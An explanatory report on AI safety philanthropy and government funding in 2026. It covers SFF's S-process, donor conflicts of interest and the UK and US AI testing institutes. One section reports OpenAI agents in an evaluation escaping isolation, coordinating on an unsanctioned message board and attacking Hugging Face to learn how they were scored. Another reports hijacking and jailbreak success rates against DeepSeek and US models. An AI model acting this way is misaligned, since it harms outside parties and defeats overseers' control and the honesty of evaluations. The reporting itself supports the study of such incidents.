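Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to avoid relying on one person's judgement. Since 2019 it has organised about $216 million in gifts through its "S-process", short for "simulation process". The fund says that several evaluators, called recommenders, each estimate how much good the next dollar would do for every applicant they assess. They then take turns, through an algorithm, giving money to the applicant for which they think the next dollar would do the most good.

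Suppose two evaluators, Ann and Ben, each control $300,000, and three organisations apply. The table shows how much each evaluator values an organisation's first, second and third $100,000. Money from either evaluator counts towards that organisation's total.

| Applicant | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | 10, 6, 2 | 8, 3, 1 |
| Testing group | 7, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Policy institute | 4, 1, 0 | 9, 7, 4 |

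Ann goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which she values at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the policy institute, which he values at 9. Ann now values a second grant to the laboratory at 6, so she chooses the testing group (7). Ben gives to the policy institute again (7), Ann returns to the laboratory (6), and Ben gives his last $100,000 to the policy institute (4). In total, the institute receives $300,000, the laboratory $200,000 and the testing group $100,000.

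If the two had averaged their values and spent the $600,000 together, each applicant would have received $200,000. Taking turns helps applicants with one enthusiastic supporter, even if the other evaluator is unimpressed. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Six evaluators in the main track contributed $46,000 of it, and three in a separate track on freedom contributed nearly all the rest. SFF also runs a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's values, so broadly liked applicants get some of the money too.

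Ann could do better by hiding her enthusiasm. If she gives her first two grants to the testing group, Ben will fund the laboratory himself on his second turn, because he values its first $100,000 at 8. Ann then adds the laboratory's second $100,000, and Ben gives his last grant to the policy institute. Every applicant gets $200,000, and the total by Ann's values rises from 28 to 32. Ann is free riding on Ben, even though both want to do good. Zvi, who has evaluated for SFF four times, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but says they can't do so without it being obvious.

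Tallinn sets each evaluator's budget according to how much he wants to rely on them, and he can adjust the grants at the end. The S-process draws on more opinions than Coefficient's procedure, but an applicant's chances still depend on how much the donor trusts the evaluators who liked the application.

### Trouble in the 2026 round

SFF's evaluators had about 200 applications to consider in 2026, up from about 120 the year before. One evaluator published a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*, while the round was still under way. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took far more. One task was to score their interest in 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. The applications were so long that the writer thinks he read none in full, and evaluators often relied on AI summaries. Some evaluators entered values that did not match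 their opinions. Until the writer objected, one experienced evaluator's figures implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million well.

The fund's operator disputed parts of this, replying that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications and that the bug that blocked the scoring task affected three applications and lasted less than a day. However, another evaluator endorsed the complaint, and Zvi considered its specific criticisms valid. The complaint's writer thought the grants were moderately good, probably achieving more than half of what a better system could have done with the same money.

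Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had to wait five months from the deadline to a decision. To ease this delay, SFF offers quick "speculation grants" through about 40 people, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, who approved more than $8 million in April and May. The results were also hard to predict. SFF (2026) planned to give the main track the largest budget, $10 million to $20 million, but that track received $13.5 million, while the freedom track received $31.2 million after an estimate of $2 million to $4 million.

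A dispute about political advocacy caused further delay. SFF tried to limit the share of money going to advocacy projects, and said it did not want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It asked a panel of nine outside organisations for advice on 30 to 35 contested grants. According to Manifund, the head of the company that runs SFF admitted in September that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", and that some applications had not advanced even though evaluators recommended them. SFF has named four of the panel's members, three of which had received SFF recommendations in 2025. They know the field well, but they may compete for SFF's money with the organisations whose grants they were advising on.

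Lightcone Commons uses the same turn-taking method but lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know. It pays them 2% of the money they direct, which may attract better evaluators but also gives them a small reason to favour larger grants.

### Why giving sped up in 2026

Coefficient Giving attributes its urgency mainly to shorter forecasts for AI that transforms society. Many experts now expect such AI sooner than they once did, perhaps within a few years. The head of Coefficient's AI grantmaking has also shortened his forecast, citing rapid progress, AI agents that write software, and AI companies' revenue growth. If he is right, a safety method that is ready in five years may be too late to use, so money saved for later loses much of its value. Coefficient considers most of its grants worthwhile even if powerful AI takes much longer, but it also has a team that plans for the next few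 years.

The other reason is that Coefficient expects many new donors. Zvi expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and most of them will be busy and have little experience of philanthropy. Organisations can't grow as soon as they receive money, because they have to find managers and researchers first. Coefficient is therefore paying for growth now, so that the new donors will find organisations able to use their money well.

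This could go wrong if the new money doesn't arrive. Organisations that hired because they expected it would all ask Coefficient for funding at once, and Coefficient is unsure how much will come or when. In the crowding-out model, a donor who expected others to give soon would hold back. Coefficient is giving early instead, which makes sense if its early grants make later ones more valuable.

### When a donor disappears

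Philanthropic funding can disappear suddenly, as the FTX Future Fund's did in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was effective altruism's best-known donor, launched the fund in February of that year. By September it had committed about $160 million, including perhaps $32 million for AI safety. FTX went bankrupt in November, a day after the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

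When FTX collapsed, grantees who had not yet received their money lost it, and some who had received it risked having to return it. US bankruptcy law can let a failed company's creditors reclaim payments from the two years before the collapse if the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return, so donations are especially exposed. A charity that had already spent a grant on salaries could owe money it no longer had. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay $26.8 million. In 2023, FTX's new managers sought information from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received.

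Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI and other long-term risks while it worked out what had happened, so some organisations lost one funder and had to wait for the other. Effective altruism's reputation also suffered. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, described several difficult years followed by a recent recovery.

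AI safety now depends even more on Tuna and Moskovitz, through Coefficient, than it did on Bankman-Fried, but their money is safer than his was. According to Forbes India, about $10 billion of it is already in their foundation, where the failure of a company would not automatically give creditors a claim on it. The couple are more likely to decide that another cause matters more than to go bankrupt. If they did, their grantees would have little hope of replacing $1 billion a year.

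Both funders are trying to bring in other donors. Coefficient received more than $200 million in commitments from other donors in 2025, but much of that helped to start funds for reducing lead poisoning and promoting economic growth. SFF made $9.7 million of its $34.3 million in 2025 recommendations conditional on grantees raising money elsewhere. This condition makes the field less dependent on Tallinn only if it attracts gifts that would not otherwise have gone to AI safety, rather than gifts that donors move from one safety group to another to claim the match.

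### Unelected donors in Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention from present harms to distant catastrophes and benefit the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. The researcher Deborah Raji argued that licensing AI would entrench those companies, because few others could afford to comply.

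Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a conservative magazine that relayed Politico's findings. This answers only part of the criticism, because a donor who pays for AI advisers has already influenced which subjects Congress hears about, whoever picks the individuals. The influence can also outlast the grant. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the programme to donors, reports that every fellow who completed it stayed in policy or public service.

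It is harder to show that the fellows changed any law, and Congress did not create the licensing system Raji feared. Donors' influence is easier to trace through advocacy groups. In 2025, SFF recommended a total of about $1.3 million for Encode and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which had co-sponsored California's SB 1047. SFF also recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, whose polls on compulsory safety tests broadly agree with independent ones. But Tallinn openly favours legal liability for AI companies, speed limits on training and off switches, and his money helps fund both groups that argue for such rules and some of the evidence that voters want them.

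US officials took up the complaint in September 2026, after Amodei and Altman called for slower development. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) describes a White House memo that attacked the movement as globalist and cult-like. David Sacks, by then an adviser to President Trump, accused groups tied to effective altruism of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" to press for tougher rules. According to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), the administration feared that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market.

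Singer replied that the officials had misunderstood a movement that aims to save lives, reduce suffering and prevent disasters. Robinson was more conciliatory, saying that effective altruists' ideas are strange enough that people can sincerely misread them, and that the movement should explain itself better. The Economist's editorial accused the critics of attacking the people because it was easier than attacking their arguments. The editorial seems right about the slogans, since a donor's philosophy doesn't affect whether a model can resist being shut down.

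The donors can answer the charge of undue influence only in part. They can fairly claim public support for stricter rules, but not for their view of which danger matters most. Pew's respondents mentioned losing control of AI less often than losing human abilities and connections. Leading the Future, which opposes these donors, has no better mandate, because it also depends on a few very rich backers. Voters can remove legislators who listen too closely to either side's donors, but have no such power over the donors themselves.

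## What happens when donors' money comes from AI companies?

The biggest donors to AI safety so far, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, made their fortunes at Facebook and Skype. Many of the next ones will owe theirs to the AI companies whose products worry safety researchers. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that $370 billion in new philanthropic assets will come mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI going public. She expects this to add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If AI safety received 5% of that, it would get $1.85 billion a year, as much as the 13 funders in Manifund's table together expect to give in 2026.

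### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each, and trading began on November 19, 2026, according to the investor guide *Anthropic IPO*. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its staff have all promised to give shares away, on different terms.

Anthropic itself will commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve, Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. At the offer price, those shares would be worth $75 billion. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which Anthropic had not disclosed as of October. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a 50% rise and the extra 2% would increase the fund from $75 billion to almost $158 billion. Whoever runs the fund will therefore have a strong interest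 in the share price.

The fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Unlike an American charity, it doesn't have to list its grants publicly, though Anthropic has promised details of the fund's governance and a report on its public benefit work. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* quotes some possible uses, including large gifts to nonprofits, payments to "specific populations" and bolder responses to AI's effects on jobs. These examples don't include safety research, so it is too early to count any of the $75 billion as safety funding.

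Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The Utah news site KSL puts the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, which implies they own about 9% of the company. The pledge isn't legally binding. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors did.

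About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge. Anthropic says that a total of roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The fund accounts for 5 percentage points of this. If the total also includes the founders' pledge, the pledge accounts for about 7.5 points more. That would leave about 7.5 points, worth over $100 billion, for employees' gifts and the company's matching shares.

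### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the New York Times on the foundation's tax filing for 2025. The foundation started that year with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI, about 26% of the company, and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares.

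In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for AI's risks. It gave no time frame, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes. The following March it promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, explains that some of this counts towards the $25 billion. $1 billion is 0.6% of what the foundation owns. The foundation isn't legally a private foundation. If it were, US law would make it pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion.

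The foundation seems to have reached its target early, because grants count toward the target once they are approved, even if they haven't been paid. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants and paid several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

Most of the money is for other causes. The table combines sums from Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) with the health-data grants that *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced in September.

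| Programme | Announced by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | $250m |
| AI resilience | More than $130m |
| Public health data | More than $125m |
| Alzheimer's and other diseases | $100m |
| Community organisations, excluding the grants of 2025 | $59.5m |

AI resilience makes up about a fifth of these sums, and only part of that is for making AI models safer. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba divides the programme between engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, AI's impact on young people and the safety of the models themselves. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million. Better indoor air cleaning, for example, could protect people from a pathogen designed with AI, but it would not make the models safer. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is nearly double the resilience total, so it may well be too high.

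AI safety used to receive a larger share of the OpenAI nonprofit's grants, though the total was much smaller. The nonprofit reported $7,610,333 in grants on its 2024 tax form. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) identifies two safety grants that made up about a quarter of that total: $1 million for a fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025, the nonprofit gave roughly $41 million, of which $40.5 million went to community organisations.

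The foundation also discloses less about its safety grants than about its community grants. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 organisations that shared $50 million in October. But by November 1, nearly five months after Zaremba wrote that his team was finalising the resilience grants, the foundation had not named the recipients. The team is small and contracts take time, which may explain the delay. Until the foundation names the recipients, outsiders cannot check whether it funds anyone who might embarrass OpenAI.

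OpenAI's leaders also largely control its foundation. The foundation formally controls the company, because it appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But Inside Philanthropy found in June that all but one of the foundation's directors also had a vote on the company's board, and one of them was OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The exception was Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If a campaign for stricter AI rules asked the foundation for money, most of the people deciding would also have a duty to run a company subject to those rules.

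### From a pledge to a grant

If an Anthropic engineer pledges $1 million of shares and the company matches them one for one, the $2 million still has to go through several intermediaries before it pays a researcher's salary.

| Stage | What can delay the money | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge and match | The engineer has not yet handed over the shares | Company-wide figures |
| Lock-up | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 | The general terms |
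| Donor-advised fund | The law sets no deadline for grants | The provider's gifts to each charity, without donors' names |
| Adviser | Too few staff to investigate projects | Whatever the adviser publishes |
| Recipient | Hiring | Often the adviser's name but not the engineer's |

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The engineer gives the shares to the charity, deducts the gift from her taxable income, and later recommends who should receive the money. The charity usually sells the shares soon after receiving them. She avoids the work of running a foundation, but because she has already taken the deduction, she has no tax reason to recommend grants quickly. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, one of the donor-advised fund providers that Anthropic uses, expects people in AI to give faster than earlier donors, though he has a commercial interest in promoting these accounts.

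The engineer may well ask someone else to choose the recipients. Longview Philanthropy designs giving plans for people who give at least $1 million a year and lets smaller donors join its private funds with $100,000 or more. Coefficient Giving wants partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and in October it appointed a managing director to expand its advice to rich donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who heads a research charity called the Wild Animal Initiative, has met a couple of Anthropic employees, but he told KSL that his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more.

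The $2 million may never reach AI safety, since even an engineer who works on AI safety could reasonably decide to give to something else. The charity GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for more donations, and Peter Singer sees the new wealth as a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would donate to a savings programme for American children.

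### A $500,000 conflict of interest

Suppose a donor holds $10 million of an AI company's shares and is considering a $200,000 grant to a group that campaigns for compulsory outside testing. If the rule passed, it would delay products and cut the share price by 5%, so she would lose $500,000. If the grant raises the chance of that from 30% to 40%, her expected loss rises by a tenth of $500,000, or $50,000. The grant therefore costs her $250,000 in effect, while the same grant for research on shutting models down would cost her $200,000, so the campaign has to look 25% better before she will choose it.

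A promise to give the shares away doesn't solve this. If she has pledged 80% of them, she would personally lose only $100,000 if the rule passed, but the causes she supports would lose $400,000. She could then sincerely oppose the rule because a higher share price would pay for more malaria nets.

The problem gets worse as the holding grows. Based on its tax filing, a 5% fall in the value of its holding would cost the OpenAI Foundation $8.35 billion, about eight years of grants at its current rate. If a $1 million grant made the rule just 0.1 percentage points more likely, the expected loss would be $8.35 million. A foundation that tried to protect its assets would hardly ever fund such a campaign.

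Shares can also make a donor too keen on a rule. If the testing requirement would hurt competitors more than her own company and raise its share price by 5%, the same $200,000 grant would effectively cost her only $150,000. So a shareholder who pays for a campaign to regulate her own company may still be motivated partly by profit.

An employee who sells her shares removes the direct financial conflict, and a donor-advised fund usually sells any shares she has donated to it. But she may be unable to sell before spring, and afterwards she may still expect new shares each year or want her colleagues' respect. If she turns the campaign down, nobody else can tell whether she found it unconvincing or wanted to protect her savings, and she may not know herself.

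### Give the shares away, refuse the money or set conditions

Coefficient Giving makes grants and sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies. Manifund reports that Coefficient and the couple's foundation now donate the shares they acquire, by default, to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Coefficient wants its AI policy grants to be independent of any stake in the companies those policies would affect. The Against Malaria Foundation reports that Coefficient could invest several hundred million dollars in this way by the end of 2027.

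This is a strong safeguard. If the malaria charity owned the $10 million of shares in the example, it would bear the $500,000 loss, and Coefficient's policy staff would have no stake to protect. The safeguard could still fail, because Coefficient also gives the charity cash. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $212 million for the charity's nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If Coefficient made up the charity's losses whenever the shares fell, a fall would still cost Coefficient money.

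The policy also doesn't determine what happens to shares that Coefficient's donors bought for themselves. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Cari Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. They have not disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold the shares or what it will fund. Tallinn also led an early investment round in Anthropic, so both of the field's established donors made some of their money from AI companies.

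The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties that are active in AI policy. This rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. However, the rule as Manifund describes it does not exclude outside investors, so a donor who held $10 million of shares in a major AI company but had never worked there might still be able to give, while a junior employee with almost no shares could not.

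Some foundations have deliberately bought shares. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had joined the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation in buying Anthropic stock from the bankrupt exchange FTX, to support responsible AI development. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that the three spent $7.5 million, less than 1% of that sale. Omidyar Network's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, said they were "under no illusions" about how much influence this gave them. A 5% fall in the share price would have cost them $375,000, so they took on a conflict much like the one in the example while gaining little influence over the company.

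Other arrangements accept company money but limit the giver's influence. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools more than £27 million from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and philanthropists. If a researcher displeases one contributor, the others can still fund the work. But nobody has published how much each one gave, so it is hard to judge how far the project depends on any of them. The OpenAI Foundation leaves its community grantees free to use any company's AI tools or none. Anthropic's Claude Corps, which places paid fellows in nonprofits, is less neutral. Fortune (2026) reports that each of at least 400 host organisations will get $10,000 and free credits to use Claude, which may turn them into customers.

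Anthropic's new fund has a different kind of condition, which bars the use of its shares for lobbying or political contributions. This stops the fund from buying favourable laws, but it could also prevent grants to groups that lobby for laws Anthropic dislikes. Anthropic can still spend other money on politics, as it did when it gave $20 million to Public First Action. It said the policies it was supporting would not serve its own interests, since they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That might be true of scrutiny in general, but Anthropic is free to choose which kind to promote.

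### Does an intermediary make the money independent?

An adviser or pooled fund partly separates the shareholder from the researcher. A laboratory that receives a grant through Longview may never learn whose shares paid for it, and so has no donor to please. However, the adviser knows who the donors are and needs them to give again next year. Suppose Anthropic's staff supply half of an adviser's budget. A grant to a campaign against Anthropic could put half of the adviser's other grants at risk, including those to laboratories unconnected to the campaign. The adviser might avoid such campaigns even if no donor asks it to.

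Having several intermediaries doesn't help much if they all rely on the same people. According to Semafor, Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and observers expect it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works for the company. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient to run the OpenAI Foundation's health programme, and the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme joined the foundation in July. An applicant who upsets one funder might reasonably worry about its chances with the others.

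Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that making guardrails for AI is a natural role for philanthropy, partly because "you don’t necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". His argument is weaker if the donors still own shares in those companies than if they have sold them.

Defenders of the new donors can reply that few people understand the danger better. An engineer who has watched a model cheat on a test may spot useful research that a retired banker would overlook. Insiders can also see why companies need outside checks. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that AI companies invest heavily in model safety but that the field also needs independent institutions to evaluate it. Insiders' experience is a good reason to take their advice on research, but a weaker reason to trust their judgement on regulation, because people who think building such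 models is reckless are less likely to work for the companies.

The better argument for taking the money is how much safety groups would lose by refusing it. If they turned down 5% of the giving that Ransohoff expects, they would forgo as much each year as philanthropists now plan to spend on the whole field. Refusing would hurt research on shutting models down and achieve little, since other researchers can test a published method whoever paid for it. Refusing makes more sense for groups that propose rules or investigate companies, because their work can change the value of the donors' shares and outsiders find it harder to check what the groups chose to leave out.

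Funders therefore don't all need the same policy. If Anthropic's employees pay for technical research, donors without AI shares can shift their money to work that shareholders have reason to avoid. Astralis is already exploring oversight of AI companies. But it hopes to raise about $100 million in 2026, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit. It therefore could not replace Coefficient if Coefficient's donors lost interest in funding their critics.

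## Why do governments pay, and what do they get?

Governments can tax the people who benefit from AI safety work, so they don't have to wait for a generous donor or a frightened company to fund it. But each government can tax only its own residents. In the $10 million example, the testing programme saves each of 100 million people $1. A country with 10 million of those people gains $10 million, which just covers the cost. A smaller country that paid for the programme alone would spend more than its residents save. A larger one would come out ahead, but it might still hope that another government will pay, so governments can free ride on one another just as individuals do.

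The United States spends far less than the UK on testing AI models, although it has about five times as many people to protect and most of the leading AI companies. On the reasoning above, it should spend more, so governments must have other reasons for paying or not paying.

### The reasons officials give

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, comes closest to the economist's argument. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers, argues that private industry leaves some problems with military AI "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. The AI Forge programme therefore offers university teams up to $1.5 million each to work on these problems. But the armed forces would use the results, so the government is partly a customer buying something it needs.

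Britain's largest recent sums are for national security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for biosecurity and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It argued that the economy would benefit from AI only if the country could withstand cyber and biological threats. Like much of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, this spending may protect people from misuse of AI without making models safer.

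The same package gives another £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain should not rely entirely on technology built overseas. If the fund does well, the government will own part of some companies that it may also have to restrain, much like a donor who holds AI shares.

Narayan also called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government's announcement of £27 million for alignment research. Safer models would probably increase trust and use. But research can reveal that a popular model is unsafe, and a minister who mainly wanted people to use AI would have little reason to publicise that.

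Incidents can also prompt spending. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the UK package, which includes £120 million for the country's AI Security Institute (AISI), to security incidents while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The shutdowns probably came too late to affect the size of the package, but the earlier incidents may well have influenced it.

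Arguments made in a budget debate are weak evidence of people's motives, because people choose the arguments they expect to work. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations, including safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, asked Congress for more money for AI testing. In their letter, they mentioned protecting the public from harm, but they mostly argued that the money would help the United States keep its lead in AI.

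### Two institutes compared

DSIT (2025), the UK's science and technology department, allocated AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year from then until March 2030 to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 will buy only what about £57 million buys in 2026–27, while the models AISI tests will be far more capable. The £120 million announced in October 2026 adds considerably to this budget, though the Treasury did not say how many years it has to cover. If AISI receives it over the three financial years to March 2030, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

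The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, Congress allowed it "up to $10,000,000" for 2026 out of NIST's $1.85 billion, about 0.5%. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* says it received the same amount in each of the previous two years.

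*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, also counts a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, as part of CAISI's funding. This brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million, and AISI has almost six times as much. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts AISI's funding at about eight times CAISI's, apparently because it leaves out the loan.

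| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Money for 2026 | £60m, before any of the extra £120m | $10m, plus about $5m from a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Recent findings | Weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic list in their own reports | No public model assessments since June 2026 |
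| Power to block a release | None | None |

Pay explains some of the difference in staff. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped experts would come to government for "tours of duty". AISI has managed to hire senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI is small but well regarded. Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was its head of AI safety in July.

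Both institutes depend on companies for access to their models. In June, Trump ordered agencies to design a scheme in which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. A company that expected a bad result could therefore decline, although it might have to explain why.

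Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none that CAISI discovered. This is good evidence that AISI finds problems that companies consider worth fixing. It is weaker evidence that CAISI doesn't, because companies decide whom to credit, and CAISI may have reported some of its findings in confidence.

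CAISI's best-known public work compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

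The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI was more careful in its report, warning that its measurements had known limitations and that it was not endorsing any model, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Lutnick also did not mention the 8%, which means that the trick worked about once in every 12 attempts. Someone worried about American models might have found that number more useful than the comparison with China.

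The institutes differ most in influence. In 2026 the US government restricted exports of Mythos and Fable, and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline. But Transformer concluded that the decision came out of a struggle between presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the test results had little effect on it. AISI has no legal powers either, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the UK's cybersecurity agency.

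### How a break-in entered the budget debate

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. The incident was a good argument for government testing because a test had gone wrong and harmed another company.

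On June 25, almost four weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, a House committee unanimously approved a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, which its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI would need.

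Two people familiar with the discussions gave Transformer another explanation. They said a House rule prevented the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the members who control spending. Even that sum would not be guaranteed, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress has to approve the money separately each year.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. The next day, Obernolte told a hearing that it "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more money. Obernolte had already asked for the same sum in June, so the break-in strengthened an existing request. But it didn't get the money through Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the bills the committee had approved had reached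 the House floor, though Obernolte hoped for a vote in December. CAISI's allocation was still $10 million in November.

Some legislators responded by proposing new government powers. Within two days of the disclosure, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In November, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced another bill, which would make developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) for review before release. Most voters say they want compulsory testing, and a new power is easier to announce than a bigger budget. But officials would still need someone to identify which models are dangerous, and CAISI's annual funding for that work is smaller than a single large grant from Coefficient Giving.

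Britain did increase its spending after the summer's incidents. The government had planned a flat budget for AISI until 2030, but a year later it added the equivalent of two years' funding. Its announcement refers to emerging threats in general and doesn't mention Hugging Face, so the break-in was probably one cause among several. Britain already had an institute that could use the money immediately, while Congress was still deciding what the US centre should be.

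### Who controls CAISI?

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's quarrel with that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run the centre alongside his own job.

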